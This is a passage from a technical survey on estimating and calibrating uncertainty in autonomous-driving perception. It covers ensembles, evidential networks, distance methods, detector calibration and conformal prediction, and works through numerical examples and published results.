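Here θₜ stands for the parameters that remain active in run t. The variance and entropy splits work as before, with runs in place of ensemble members. This method requires training only one network, but the computation must still be run several times. The spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the designer chose for other reasons, and all the runs share any errors the network learned in training.

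*The Road to Safety* reports that ensembles often outperform other epistemic methods, and Valdenegro-Toro found that they separated the two kinds of uncertainty best overall. But the members of an ensemble can still share errors. For example, a network that estimates distance from apparent height, and has trained almost entirely on adults, could mistake a 1.2 m child at 30 metres for a 1.7 m adult at 42.5 metres, because both look equally tall. If three such networks estimate 42, 42.5 and 43 metres, the standard deviation of their estimates is only 0.4 m, but their mean is wrong by 12.5 m.

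Jiménez and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. They trained an ensemble to fit a curve that wiggled sharply in a region with almost no noise. The members smoothed over the wiggles in the same way, so the estimated aleatoric uncertainty there was high and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, when the opposite was true.

Ensemble members also train on the same data, so their spread reflects only the effect of the random start. To measure how much a different sample would change the predictions, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, with 10 random starts for each. A ten-member ensemble's epistemic estimate was lower than the variance across those networks. Giving each member a different resample of the data did not close this gap in their tests, and it lowered performance in the 2017 work that introduced deep ensembles for estimating uncertainty.

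### Evidential networks

An evidential network produces both kinds of uncertainty in a single run. For each class k it outputs a positive number αₖ, which designers interpret as an amount of evidence. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average is

pₖ = αₖ / S, where S = Σⱼ αⱼ

and it becomes narrower as S grows. For three classes, outputs of (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third. The large numbers stand for ample evidence that the case is ambiguous, and the small ones for no evidence at all.

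Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that, for a wide class of these methods, the output that training rewards most is αₖ = 1 + ηₖ/λ. Here ηₖ is the true probability of class k, and λ is a setting that the engineer picks before training. Take an image whose true class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With λ at 0.01, the ideal output is (71, 21, 11), and the sum S is 103. With λ at 0.1, the ideal output is (8, 3, 2), and S is 13. This change in λ also lowers the stated probability of the most likely class from 0.69 to 0.62. The number of training images does not appear in the formula, so the ideal "evidence" is the same whether the network learns from a thousand images or a billion.

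Shen and colleagues then trained evidential networks on samples of increasing size. Accuracy rose, but the epistemic estimate barely changed, although by definition it should shrink towards zero as the sample grows. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) had already criticised the approach. Shen and colleagues found errors in its proofs but reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues describe evidential measures of epistemic uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. Comparing them may show which of two images is less familiar, but their size has no fixed meaning.

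Ranking inputs by uncertainty can be enough for some purposes. Shen and colleagues regard evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which explains their good benchmark results. In the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, two evidential methods were clearly the best at identifying wrong answers, but their lower accuracy cancelled this advantage when the system could decline to answer. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) traces the drop in accuracy on large, complex datasets to a flaw that prevents these networks from learning from some training examples, and proposes a correction to the loss function.

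To fix the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, Shen and colleagues train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The estimate then shrinks with more data, as it should. Training takes more computation, but the car still runs only one network.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Some methods skip probability and ask how far an input lies from anything in the training set. Comparing raw pixels would be useless, since a white van and a black van differ in almost every pixel. These methods compare *features* instead, the list of numbers h into which the network's inner layers convert an image. The Mahalanobis method records the average features μₖ of each class and their covariance matrix C, then computes

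d²(x) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

for the nearest class. Dividing by the covariance means that a gap counts for more in a direction in which the training images hardly vary. One run of the network is enough.

The distance may fail to reveal a strange object, because an ordinary network may convert it into almost the same features as a familiar one, and no later step can then tell them apart. Spectral normalisation partly remedies this by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps the network preserve distances. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) found that spectral normalisation improved four methods that derive their estimates from a single network's features, but did not improve ensembles or dropout.

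An input can be unusual without being far from the training data. Wizgall and colleagues trained seventeen methods on the chemical properties of white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimates could pick out red wines. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, several methods scored about 0.98, and so did simply measuring distance from the training data. The researchers then kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so the remaining difference lay in unusual combinations of ordinary values. An ensemble of networks now did best, at 0.67, while two of the earlier top-scoring methods fell to about 0.54. A similar input in driving might be a pedestrian on a motorway, where each is ordinary but the combination is unusual.

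A method's ranking can also depend on how it was tuned. In Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis method was best at detecting corrupted photographs at the severity level used for tuning, but not at the next level up. Its scores also did not indicate which familiar photographs people found ambiguous, so it cannot replace an aleatoric estimate.

### What an object detector must state

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, an object detector has to find an unknown number of objects and draw a box around each. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector trained with the Gaussian loss to predict a variance for each of a box's four coordinates. Earlier work on this kind of detector showed that the variances rise with distance, occlusion and poor image quality. Ries and colleagues note that the raw variances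 are typically miscalibrated, but using them still helped to make conformal ranges (ranges set from past errors) narrower for easy boxes and wider for hard ones.

Errors of a few pixels in a bounding box can cause large errors in estimated distance. Suppose a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, so that a 1.7 m adult at 30 metres appears 57 pixels tall. If the top and bottom edges of the box have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 pixels each, the standard deviation is 2.8 pixels for the height and 1.5 m for the distance that software infers from it. At 60 metres, the same pixel errors give a standard deviation of 6 m in distance. If both edges tend to shift together, the height is more reliable than this, but representing that requires a covariance as well as a separate variance for each of the four edges.

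Many detectors score each class separately from 0 to 1 instead of using softmax. The scores need not add up to 1, so an object that fits none of the classes, such as a mattress, can score low on all of them. This avoids a confident wrong label, but the detector usually discards the object because it reports only candidates that score above a threshold.

Uncertainty about whether an object exists is separate from uncertainty about what it is. If the output is "60% pedestrian, 40% cyclist", the car should brake in either case, but "60% pedestrian, 40% nothing there" may be a reflection in a shop window. A single score of 0.6 for "pedestrian" does not distinguish the two. An ensemble can also lose this information when the software decides which boxes from different members belong to the same object and averages them. Suppose two members place a pedestrian at 29.9 and 30.1 metres and the third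 reports nothing. The average is 30 metres with a tiny variance, because the calculation ignores the missing box, which was the only sign of doubt.

A pedestrian whom every ensemble member misses, like a car hidden by glare, has no box, so none of the methods above can attach an estimate to her. Lowering the detection threshold recovers some misses but adds phantom objects. Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and the occupancy map that McAllister and colleagues sketched in 2017 both give an estimate for every part of the image. But if the network confuses a grey coat with tarmac, it may still label those pixels "road" with high confidence.

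What engineers can do is measure how often the detector misses things in given conditions, using test drives in which people or better sensors have marked every pedestrian. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone is standing at a certain bus stop, and for simplicity that the detector never reports people who are not there. If it finds 98% of pedestrians in clear weather, the chance that someone is there after it reports nothing is

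0.05 × 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

If the network finds only 60% of them in fog, the chance that one is present when it reports nothing is 2.1%, twenty times as high. The planner can use that figure, but it comes from test records and a judgement about the weather, not from the network.

### Two comparisons on driving data

*Hyperdimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Uncertainty Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles Perception* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents HyperDUM, a distance method for deciding how much to trust each sensor. HyperDUM turns the features from each sensor into very long vectors and adds up the training vectors for each condition, such as night or rain, to form a prototype. At run time, it compares new features with the prototypes. Another layer learns to scale each sensor's features by a factor between 0 and 1 before the network combines them.

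On aiMotive, a driving dataset with camera, lidar and radar data, HyperDUM reached an average precision of 66.70 out of 100. (Both missed and false detections lower this score.) The paper emphasises the gain of 2.01 points over LDU, another distance method. HyperDUM's gain over the same network with no uncertainty method, which scored 65.67, was 1.03 points. All four rival methods, including dropout and an evidential method, scored lower than that network, at 63.13 to 64.69.

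In a second task, which labels every pixel, HyperDUM gained 1.29 points over the plain network on validation data. The supplement to *Hyperdimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Uncertainty Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles Perception* reports a gain of 0.69 on separate test data. The gain on validation data was 0.61 when the researchers left one type of weather out of training, a test closer to what a car will meet. These small improvements show that the weighting helped the detector, but not that the uncertainty estimates were correct.

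For objects more than 75 metres away in rain, the plain network scored 42.65, HyperDUM 40.54 and dropout 26.13. Chen and colleagues suggest that the weighting layer shrank the features of distant, rain-blurred objects, while the plain network could still detect that something was there. An uncertainty method can thus make a network miss objects, and missed objects get no uncertainty estimate.

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) uses an uncertainty estimate to control the speed of a driverless racing car. The car follows a track marked by cones, and a network classifies each camera image as one of seven track layouts, from a sharp left to a sharp right. This is a *random-set network*, which can assign probability to a set of classes without dividing it among them. For example, it might assign 0.4 to "medium left" and 0.6 to the set "medium or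 sharp left".

After training and validation on 735 images, the random-set network was right on 75.5% of 184 test images, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. Its lead over the ordinary network was 14 images, and the sampling error on each percentage is more than 3 points. Another 268 images showed fallen cones, random cones or confusing junctions. The random-set network's entropy was clearly higher on these than on normal images. The paper claims better calibration but reports no calibration score.

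On the track, the car drove at the planner's full speed while the entropy was below 2.2, slowed in steps above that, and stopped at 2.6. The paper gives some entropies in nats, but the entropy over seven classes cannot exceed 1.95 nats, so the thresholds are presumably in bits, where the maximum is 2.81. If so, 2.2 bits is the entropy of a choice between about 4.6 equally likely layouts, which seems high for driving at full speed. The car still slowed down and stopped often among fallen and random cones. The trial did not compare it with a car that used the ordinary network's entropy, so it does not show whether random sets improve driving.

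### Can the two kinds be told apart in practice?

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful only if the two estimates differ. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order. A team that used the epistemic estimate to choose images for labelling would have chosen almost the same ones with the aleatoric estimate. Some of the correlation is real, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers estimated that the real correlation is at most 0.45. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* highlights another problem from the same benchmark, where the aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar images better than the epistemic ones.

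Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, replied that nobody knows the true uncertainties of real images. They took 13 real tabular datasets and generated the target values from known random processes, so that they could calculate the true uncertainties. When epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of explanations that the data still allowed, the true aleatoric and epistemic values had an average correlation of 0.42. An ensemble's estimates of the two were slightly less correlated than the true values, while an evidential network's correlation was 0.15 too high. The earlier criticism was therefore too harsh on ensembles.

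It was less unfair when "epistemic" also included the network's systematic error, as it probably should for a system that acts on the result. The excess was then 0.10 for the ensemble and 0.35 for the evidential network. Independent estimates can also be inaccurate. Across all the methods, the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and the evidential network was one of the two worst. These tests used tables of numbers and small networks, so the results may not apply to camera images.

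Others reply that the critics expect one number to serve several purposes. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared methods on detecting unfamiliar images, choosing images to label and recognising avoidable errors. The methods' rankings differed between tasks, and the paper shows that each task has a different ideal score. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* grants that the popular entropy measures can be poor estimates of what they are meant to measure, but explains how they can still guide data collection.

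Methods can also be designed to separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the two. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) takes the epistemic part from an ensemble's variance and learns the aleatoric part separately. The epistemic part tracked the model's errors, while the aleatoric part was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The aleatoric part followed disagreement between human labellers only where the dataset recorded that disagreement, so this approach needs several people to label each image.

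The dispute matters less for planning a moving car's path, which has to allow for a badly located pedestrian whatever the reason, than for engineers deciding whether to collect night-time images or buy a radar. Jiménez and colleagues advise them to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and to check for systematic errors separately. A team can also repeat Shen and colleagues' test by training on a quarter, half and all of its data and checking whether the epistemic estimate for familiar scenes falls as the data grows. An ensemble might well pass this test and still place the child at 42 metres, an error that only test images of children at known distances would expose.

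## Testing whether the stated probabilities are true

To test whether the detections that a detector scores at 0.95 are right 95% of the time, engineers run it on test images in which people have marked the objects. They sort the detections into bins by score, then compute each bin's average score and the share of its detections that were right. A *reliability diagram* plots that share against the average score. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean it is overconfident.

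Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 detections fall into three bins:

| Stated score | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of detections:

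ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |share rightₘ − average scoreₘ| = 0.030 + 0.015 + 0.020 = 0.065

Completely correcting the scores in the worst bin would only lower the ECE to 0.045, even though nearly two thirds of the bin's detections are false. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also gives the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here. This figure is less reliable when the bin contains few detections. With 100 detections, the sampling error on the fraction that are true, 0.35, is about 0.05, and with ten it would be about 0.15.

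A detector that gave all 1,000 detections the same score of 0.815, the overall share that were right, would have an ECE of zero. Negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p) where p is the probability given to what happened, penalises this. It is 0.48 for that detector and 0.43 for the one in the table, and would be 0.41 if each bin's score equalled its observed share. However, it can give too much weight to extreme probabilities, according to Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. A false detection adds 3.0 to the sum being averaged at a score of 0.95 but 13.8 at 0.999999, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average.

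Distances need a different test, because an estimated distance is never exactly right. If a network outputs a distance and a standard deviation, the true distance should fall within 1.64 standard deviations of the estimate in 90% of cases, and within 0.67 in half of them. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) compares stated and observed coverage at every level from 0 to 100%. The average gap between the two is called the miscalibration area. If every stated standard deviation is half what it should be, the 90% ranges contain only 59% of the true distances, and the area is 0.20.

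This test covers only detections that match a real object, and Beemelmanns and colleagues count a match only when the two are within 2 metres of each other. The child at 30 metres whom the ensemble placed at 42 would therefore count as one false alarm and one missed object, and the 12-metre error would not enter the distance score.

### Right on average, wrong for distant pedestrians

A detector can have zero calibration error overall even though its scores are wrong for both near and distant pedestrians. For example, 1,000 pedestrian detections might all have a score of 0.80. If 680 of the 800 near detections (85%) and 120 of the 200 distant ones (60%) are correct, the total is 800 out of 1,000, which matches the score. The same can happen with day and night if the test set has few night scenes.

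Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, found this kind of pattern in a real detector. Its calibration error depended strongly on the box's position and grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement first appears. The error also varied with the box's width and height. A correction based on the score alone can fix the average over the whole image, but it changes a given score by the same amount whether the box is in the middle or at the edge.

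Their remedy is to include the box in the correction. In its simplest form, the new probability is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·s + c)))

where s lists the raw score and the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, and the weights w and the constant c come from test data. Two boxes with the same score can then receive different probabilities. This version has only six parameters. Sorting detections into bins by all five quantities would be more flexible, but ten bins for each quantity makes 100,000 bins, and most would be empty.

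Accuracy figures don't reveal these differences. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared two detectors with the same average precision on medium-sized objects and found that one was better calibrated on them. Each box includes its position and size but not the light or weather, so a team has to label its test images by those conditions and calculate the calibration error separately for each.

### Recalibration

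Engineers can often improve the scores without retraining the network by fitting a correction to its outputs. They need to fit it on images that the network did not train on. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* warns against assuming that a detector is well calibrated just because it was corrected on its training data.

 The same paper, from 2021, also describes a bias in detectors' confidence that depends on the size of the box.

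*Temperature scaling* divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out images. In the earlier softmax example, a T of 3 would undo the tripling and bring the pedestrian output back from 0.95 to 0.67. The scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't change the network's accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

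A single temperature cannot correct every pattern of error. If the detector in the table scores each class separately, a T of 1.34 lowers 0.95 to the correct 0.90. But it also lowers 0.75 to 0.69, when the right value is 0.80, and lowers 0.55 only to 0.54, when the right value is 0.35. No temperature can correct the 0.55, because temperature scaling can move such scores towards or away from 0.5 but not across it.

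*Isotonic regression* replaces each score with a value from a fitted step function that never decreases. It would map the three scores in the table to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.35, reducing the error on those detections to zero. This flexibility requires more data. For one lidar detector with ten classes, Beemelmanns and colleagues needed 10 parameters to fit a temperature for each class and 1,364 to fit a step function for each. On Guo and colleagues' 110-layer classifier, isotonic regression reduced the ECE only to 5.0%.

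Neither method can separate the near pedestrians from the distant ones when both have a score of 0.80, because the score is its only input. The methods also can't recover a missed object, because it has no score to correct. For the same reason, Küppers and colleagues define calibration by the share of reported detections that are correct.

### Fog, darkness and a new city

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out images and the images in use come from the same distribution. To test what happens when they don't, Ovadia and colleagues applied blur, noise and other distortions to ImageNet photographs. The median ECE was 0.102 for an ordinary network, 0.072 with temperature scaling and 0.032 for an ensemble of ten. On a set of advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than no correction. For some years, researchers took this to mean that recalibration fails under distribution shift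 and that ensembles work best.

Recent results from driving only partly support that. Beemelmanns and colleagues recalibrated a camera detector and a lidar detector on normal scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes, then tested them on the same kind of scenes with simulated fog, snow, darkness and sensor faults. The table gives the calibration error in per cent.

| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
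|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, shared by all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Temperature, one per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic, one per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic, one per class, with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

According to the paper, ordinary recalibration performs nearly as poorly on corrupted data as no calibration. Its figures show this for the camera detector with a shared correction, but not for isotonic regression fitted to each class. The errors with that per-class correction were two to four times as large as on normal scenes, but still far smaller than with no correction.

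The last row is the paper's own method, which adds a density measure of how closely a detection's features resemble those of correctly detected training objects. The average gain is small, and the effect varied by condition. For the camera, the density measure reduced the error in darkness from 8.4 to 6.5 but raised it in fog from 5.9 to 6.9, and it made the lidar detector worse in fog and snow. This may be because Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted the correction on normal scenes, which don't show how much an unfamiliar detection's score should fall in fog. The method did better in a new city. When the camera detector was trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, its error was 10.1 without correction, 5.1 with isotonic regression for each class and 3.6 with density added.

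Ensembles did not do as well as they had in 2019. Even on normal scenes, an ensemble of six camera detectors had a calibration error of 9.1, slightly worse than the single uncorrected detector, and its average precision was 33.2, compared with the single detector's 38.3. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the step that merges the members' boxes, which tends to combine neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. The 2019 result may therefore still hold for classifiers, which have no boxes to merge.

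Simulated fog differs from real fog, however. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The ECE of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain.

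Three detectors of the YOLO family kept an ECE of about 0.02 or less in all conditions, and Mahin and colleagues conclude that their confidence is more reliable. But at night the average precision of one of them, YOLO11m, fell by 54%, and the share of pedestrians it found fell from 55% to 36%. Its ECE, which did not account for the additional missed pedestrians, improved slightly from 0.021 to 0.014.

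Such a low ECE may also depend on which boxes are counted. Suppose the detector in the first table also outputs 9,000 candidates with a score of 0.01, and 1% of them are correct. The ECE falls from 0.065 to 0.0065, although the detections that matter are unchanged. It is safer to measure calibration on the detections that pass the threshold the car will use, as Kuzucu and colleagues proposed in 2024. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, note that in this work isotonic regression nearly halved the calibration error in simulated fog, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

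Missed objects need to be counted separately. Taylor and colleagues chose a score threshold at which a detector missed at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, with the same threshold, the detector missed 28 to 36%. They could bring the figure back to 20% by lowering the threshold, but then the detector raised 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

### What noisy labels hide

All of these scores are computed as if the human labels were correct. Suppose that 95% of the detections given a confidence of 0.95 are real pedestrians, but the annotators overlooked 4% of those pedestrians. The measured share is then 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.91, so a perfectly calibrated detector looks overconfident. Recalibrating it on these labels would make it worse by lowering its confidence in such detections to about 0.91.

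If label errors cause 1% of detections to be wrongly marked as correct or incorrect, the measured ECE can be off by up to one percentage point. Adding density lowered the measured ECE on corrupted camera images by 0.2 points. Both methods were scored against the same labels, so their ranking may well be right, but we can infer little about the true error from such a small difference.

Distance estimates have the same problem. If a network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the annotators' errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the differences between the network's estimates and the labels have a standard deviation of 0.36 m. The Gaussian loss treats the labels as exact, so the network learns to output 0.36 m as its uncertainty. If the annotators always draw boxes slightly too near, the network learns that bias too, and no test against the same labels can reveal it.

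People sometimes disagree about what an image shows. Taylor and colleagues cite Hulsman and colleagues, who set the threshold of a lung-nodule detector to limit missed nodules. The detector raised 2.25 false alarms per scan when a nodule counted only if at least three readers had marked it, and 118 per scan on a set with less agreement among readers. Some of those "false" alarms may have been nodules that most readers missed.

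The rule for matching a box to an object adds noise to the test. A common rule counts a detection as correct if the two boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area. A pedestrian 15 metres away may be 33 pixels wide, and a sideways error of 3 pixels leaves an overlap of 83%. At 60 metres the same pedestrian is 8 pixels wide, and the same error leaves 45%, so the detection counts as incorrect. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies tiny figures in infrared images from drones, points out that rescaling the scores afterwards cannot fix a poor definition of "correct". The overlap rule's stability is doubtful for pedestrians at 60 metres, although the paper considers the rule stable for cameras on vehicles.

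Labels are less reliable for images taken in real bad weather. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the annotator may miss her too, and the test then doesn't count the detector's miss. Simulated fog avoids this problem because the labels come from the clear version of the scene. For real fog, a team needs labels from another source, such as a second sensor or a record of where people were standing.

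## Setting error bounds with conformal prediction

Recalibration corrects the probabilities that a network states, but a planner often needs a single number, such as how far a pedestrian might be from her estimated position. *Conformal prediction* takes that number directly from past errors. It works with any network and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. In the common version, split conformal prediction, an engineer takes four steps:

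1. Choose an error score, such as the distance in metres between the estimated and true positions.
2. Run the finished network on n held-out cases and compute the score for each.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − d)⌉, where d is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use that score as the margin around every new estimate.

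With 199 held-out pedestrians and an accepted error rate of 10%, the position in the sorted list of errors is 200 × 0.9 = 180. If the 180th smallest error is 1.8 m, the system reports that each new pedestrian is within 1.8 m of her estimated location. With eight cases or fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Binny and Dixit (2025) then set the margin to infinity in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, because so few cases cannot support a finite 90% range.

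### Why the ranked error is enough

The proof assumes only that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so a case's place in the order carries no information about its error. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a short version of the proof in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, which runs as follows for the 199 pedestrians.

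If there are no ties, the new pedestrian's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 when ranked with the 199 old ones, because the cases are exchangeable. Her error is within the margin exactly when its rank is 180 or lower, which has probability 180/200, or 90%. For other values of n and d, the probability is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − d)⌉ / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − d and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

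The proof does not assume that the network is accurate, so a poor network gets the same 90% coverage guarantee as a good one, but with a wider margin.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 199 pedestrians that the engineer might have collected. The true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and roughly one set in twenty gives less than 86%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) raises this objection to a related method. Binny and Dixit use a stricter version of the guarantee, which holds for 99% of calibration sets. Collecting more data also reduces the variation, and with 10,000 cases the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

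A fixed margin of 1.8 m is too wide for a pedestrian in plain view and may be too narrow for one half hidden by a van. If the network also predicts a standard deviation, engineers can divide each error by it and rank the ratios. If the 180th smallest ratio is 2, each margin is twice the predicted standard deviation, so a pedestrian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m gets a margin of 1 m, and one with 2 m gets 4 m. This method also corrects the margins when the network predicts standard deviations half as large as they should be, because all the ratios double.

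### Boxes and trajectories

A bounding box has four coordinates, and the range predicted for each can fail separately. If each range fails in 10% of cases, at least one of the four may fail in up to 40%, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. To guarantee 90%, engineers must limit each range's failure rate to 2.5%, which requires at least 39 calibration boxes.

Ries and colleagues tested such ranges on three driving datasets. With a 10% error rate allowed per coordinate, the ranges contained the whole true box in 69 to 75% of cases. Independent errors would have given 66%, so errors in the four coordinates tend to occur together. Scaling the margins by the predicted standard deviation lowered coverage by 2 or 3 percentage points but made the boxes tighter. The overlap between the true box and the enlarged one rose from 75% to 80% on KITTI and from 45% to 51% on CODA, a collection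 of unusual road scenes.

Ries and colleagues calibrated the margins on 80% of the CODA detections and tested them on the rest. The paper presents CODA as a test under distribution shift because the detector was trained on a different dataset, but there was no such shift between the data used to calibrate the margins and the data used to test them. The result therefore does not show that margins set on ordinary roads would hold in unusual scenes.

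They also let the margin depend on the object's class. Their method lists the classes the object might plausibly belong to, then uses the widest margin for any of them. On KITTI, they allowed a 5% error rate per coordinate, which set a target coverage of about 80%, and the method covered 88% of boxes. None of these figures includes missed pedestrians.

Forecasts raise the same problem over time, because a planner needs the range to contain the pedestrian at every future step. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) divide the accepted error rate equally among the steps. For 12 steps and a joint rate of 10%, each step gets 0.83%, or 1 in 120. The position ⌈(n + 1) × 119/120⌉ then exists in the sorted list of errors only if n is at least 119. With exactly 119 cases, the margin at each step is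 the largest error in the data, so a single mislabelled trajectory could set it.

Alternatively, engineers can give each trajectory one score, its largest error at any step. Nine trajectories are then enough for a finite 90% margin, but every step gets the same margin. In the hand calculation for the walking pedestrian, the standard deviation was 0.58 m after one second and 1.58 m after five, so a margin that suits the fifth second is nearly three times as wide as the first needs.

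*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a copula, a function that describes how errors at different time steps vary together. It sets separate ranges for four kinds of scene in nuPlan, a dataset of real driving, and forecasts 8 seconds ahead. Its "roundabout" category consists of pick-up and drop-off areas.

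| Scene | Coverage, 90% target | Average area | Coverage, 95% target | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Pick-up and drop-off | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

Coverage for lane changes fell slightly short of both targets. At intersections, the 90% range was as large as a 26 m by 26 m square, and a planner that had to avoid it could hardly cross. Shu and colleagues also measure coverage leniently. They count a case as covered if the true path stays within the range around any one of several predicted paths, although the planner doesn't know in advance which one that will be.

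Motorway traffic is easier to predict. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) use drone footage of German motorways to forecast vehicle trajectories 5 seconds ahead. With 685 calibration cases and a 95% target, coverage was 95.4% for an ensemble and 95.7% for Monte Carlo dropout. The ensemble's ranges were narrower, averaging 2.11 compared with 2.61 (presumably in metres). But the 95% target applies to each time step separately, so the chance that a vehicle stays within its range for all 5 seconds is lower, and the paper does not report it.

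### Averages and rare dangers

Suppose a 90% margin is tested on 1,000 pedestrians. It holds for 888 of the 960 who walk steadily along the pavement and for 12 of the 40 who suddenly step into the road. The margin meets its 90% target overall because it holds for 900 pedestrians, but it fails for 70% of those who step into the road, the people the car most needs to avoid.

Separate margins for each kind of case, like those of Shu and colleagues, can correct this if the groups are the right ones and each has enough examples. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration cases per class, but their rarer classes had fewer. The car must also recognise the group in time. For example, it must apply the margin for people who step into the road before they step out.

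### When the cases are not exchangeable

Driving data break the assumption behind the proof in several ways. At 20 frames per second, 200 consecutive camera frames show ten seconds of the same street, and a network that misjudges a pedestrian in one frame will probably misjudge her in the next. Counting these frames as 200 independent cases makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) avoids this by combining all the errors from one mission of a robot team into one score for each type of robot. Errors within a mission can then depend on each other, as long as the missions are independent.

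Conditions also change between calibration and use. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the causes. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove that coverage falls by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If it is 0.07, a 90% range still covers at least 83% of cases. But engineers need data from the new conditions to measure this distance, and with enough data they could recalibrate instead.

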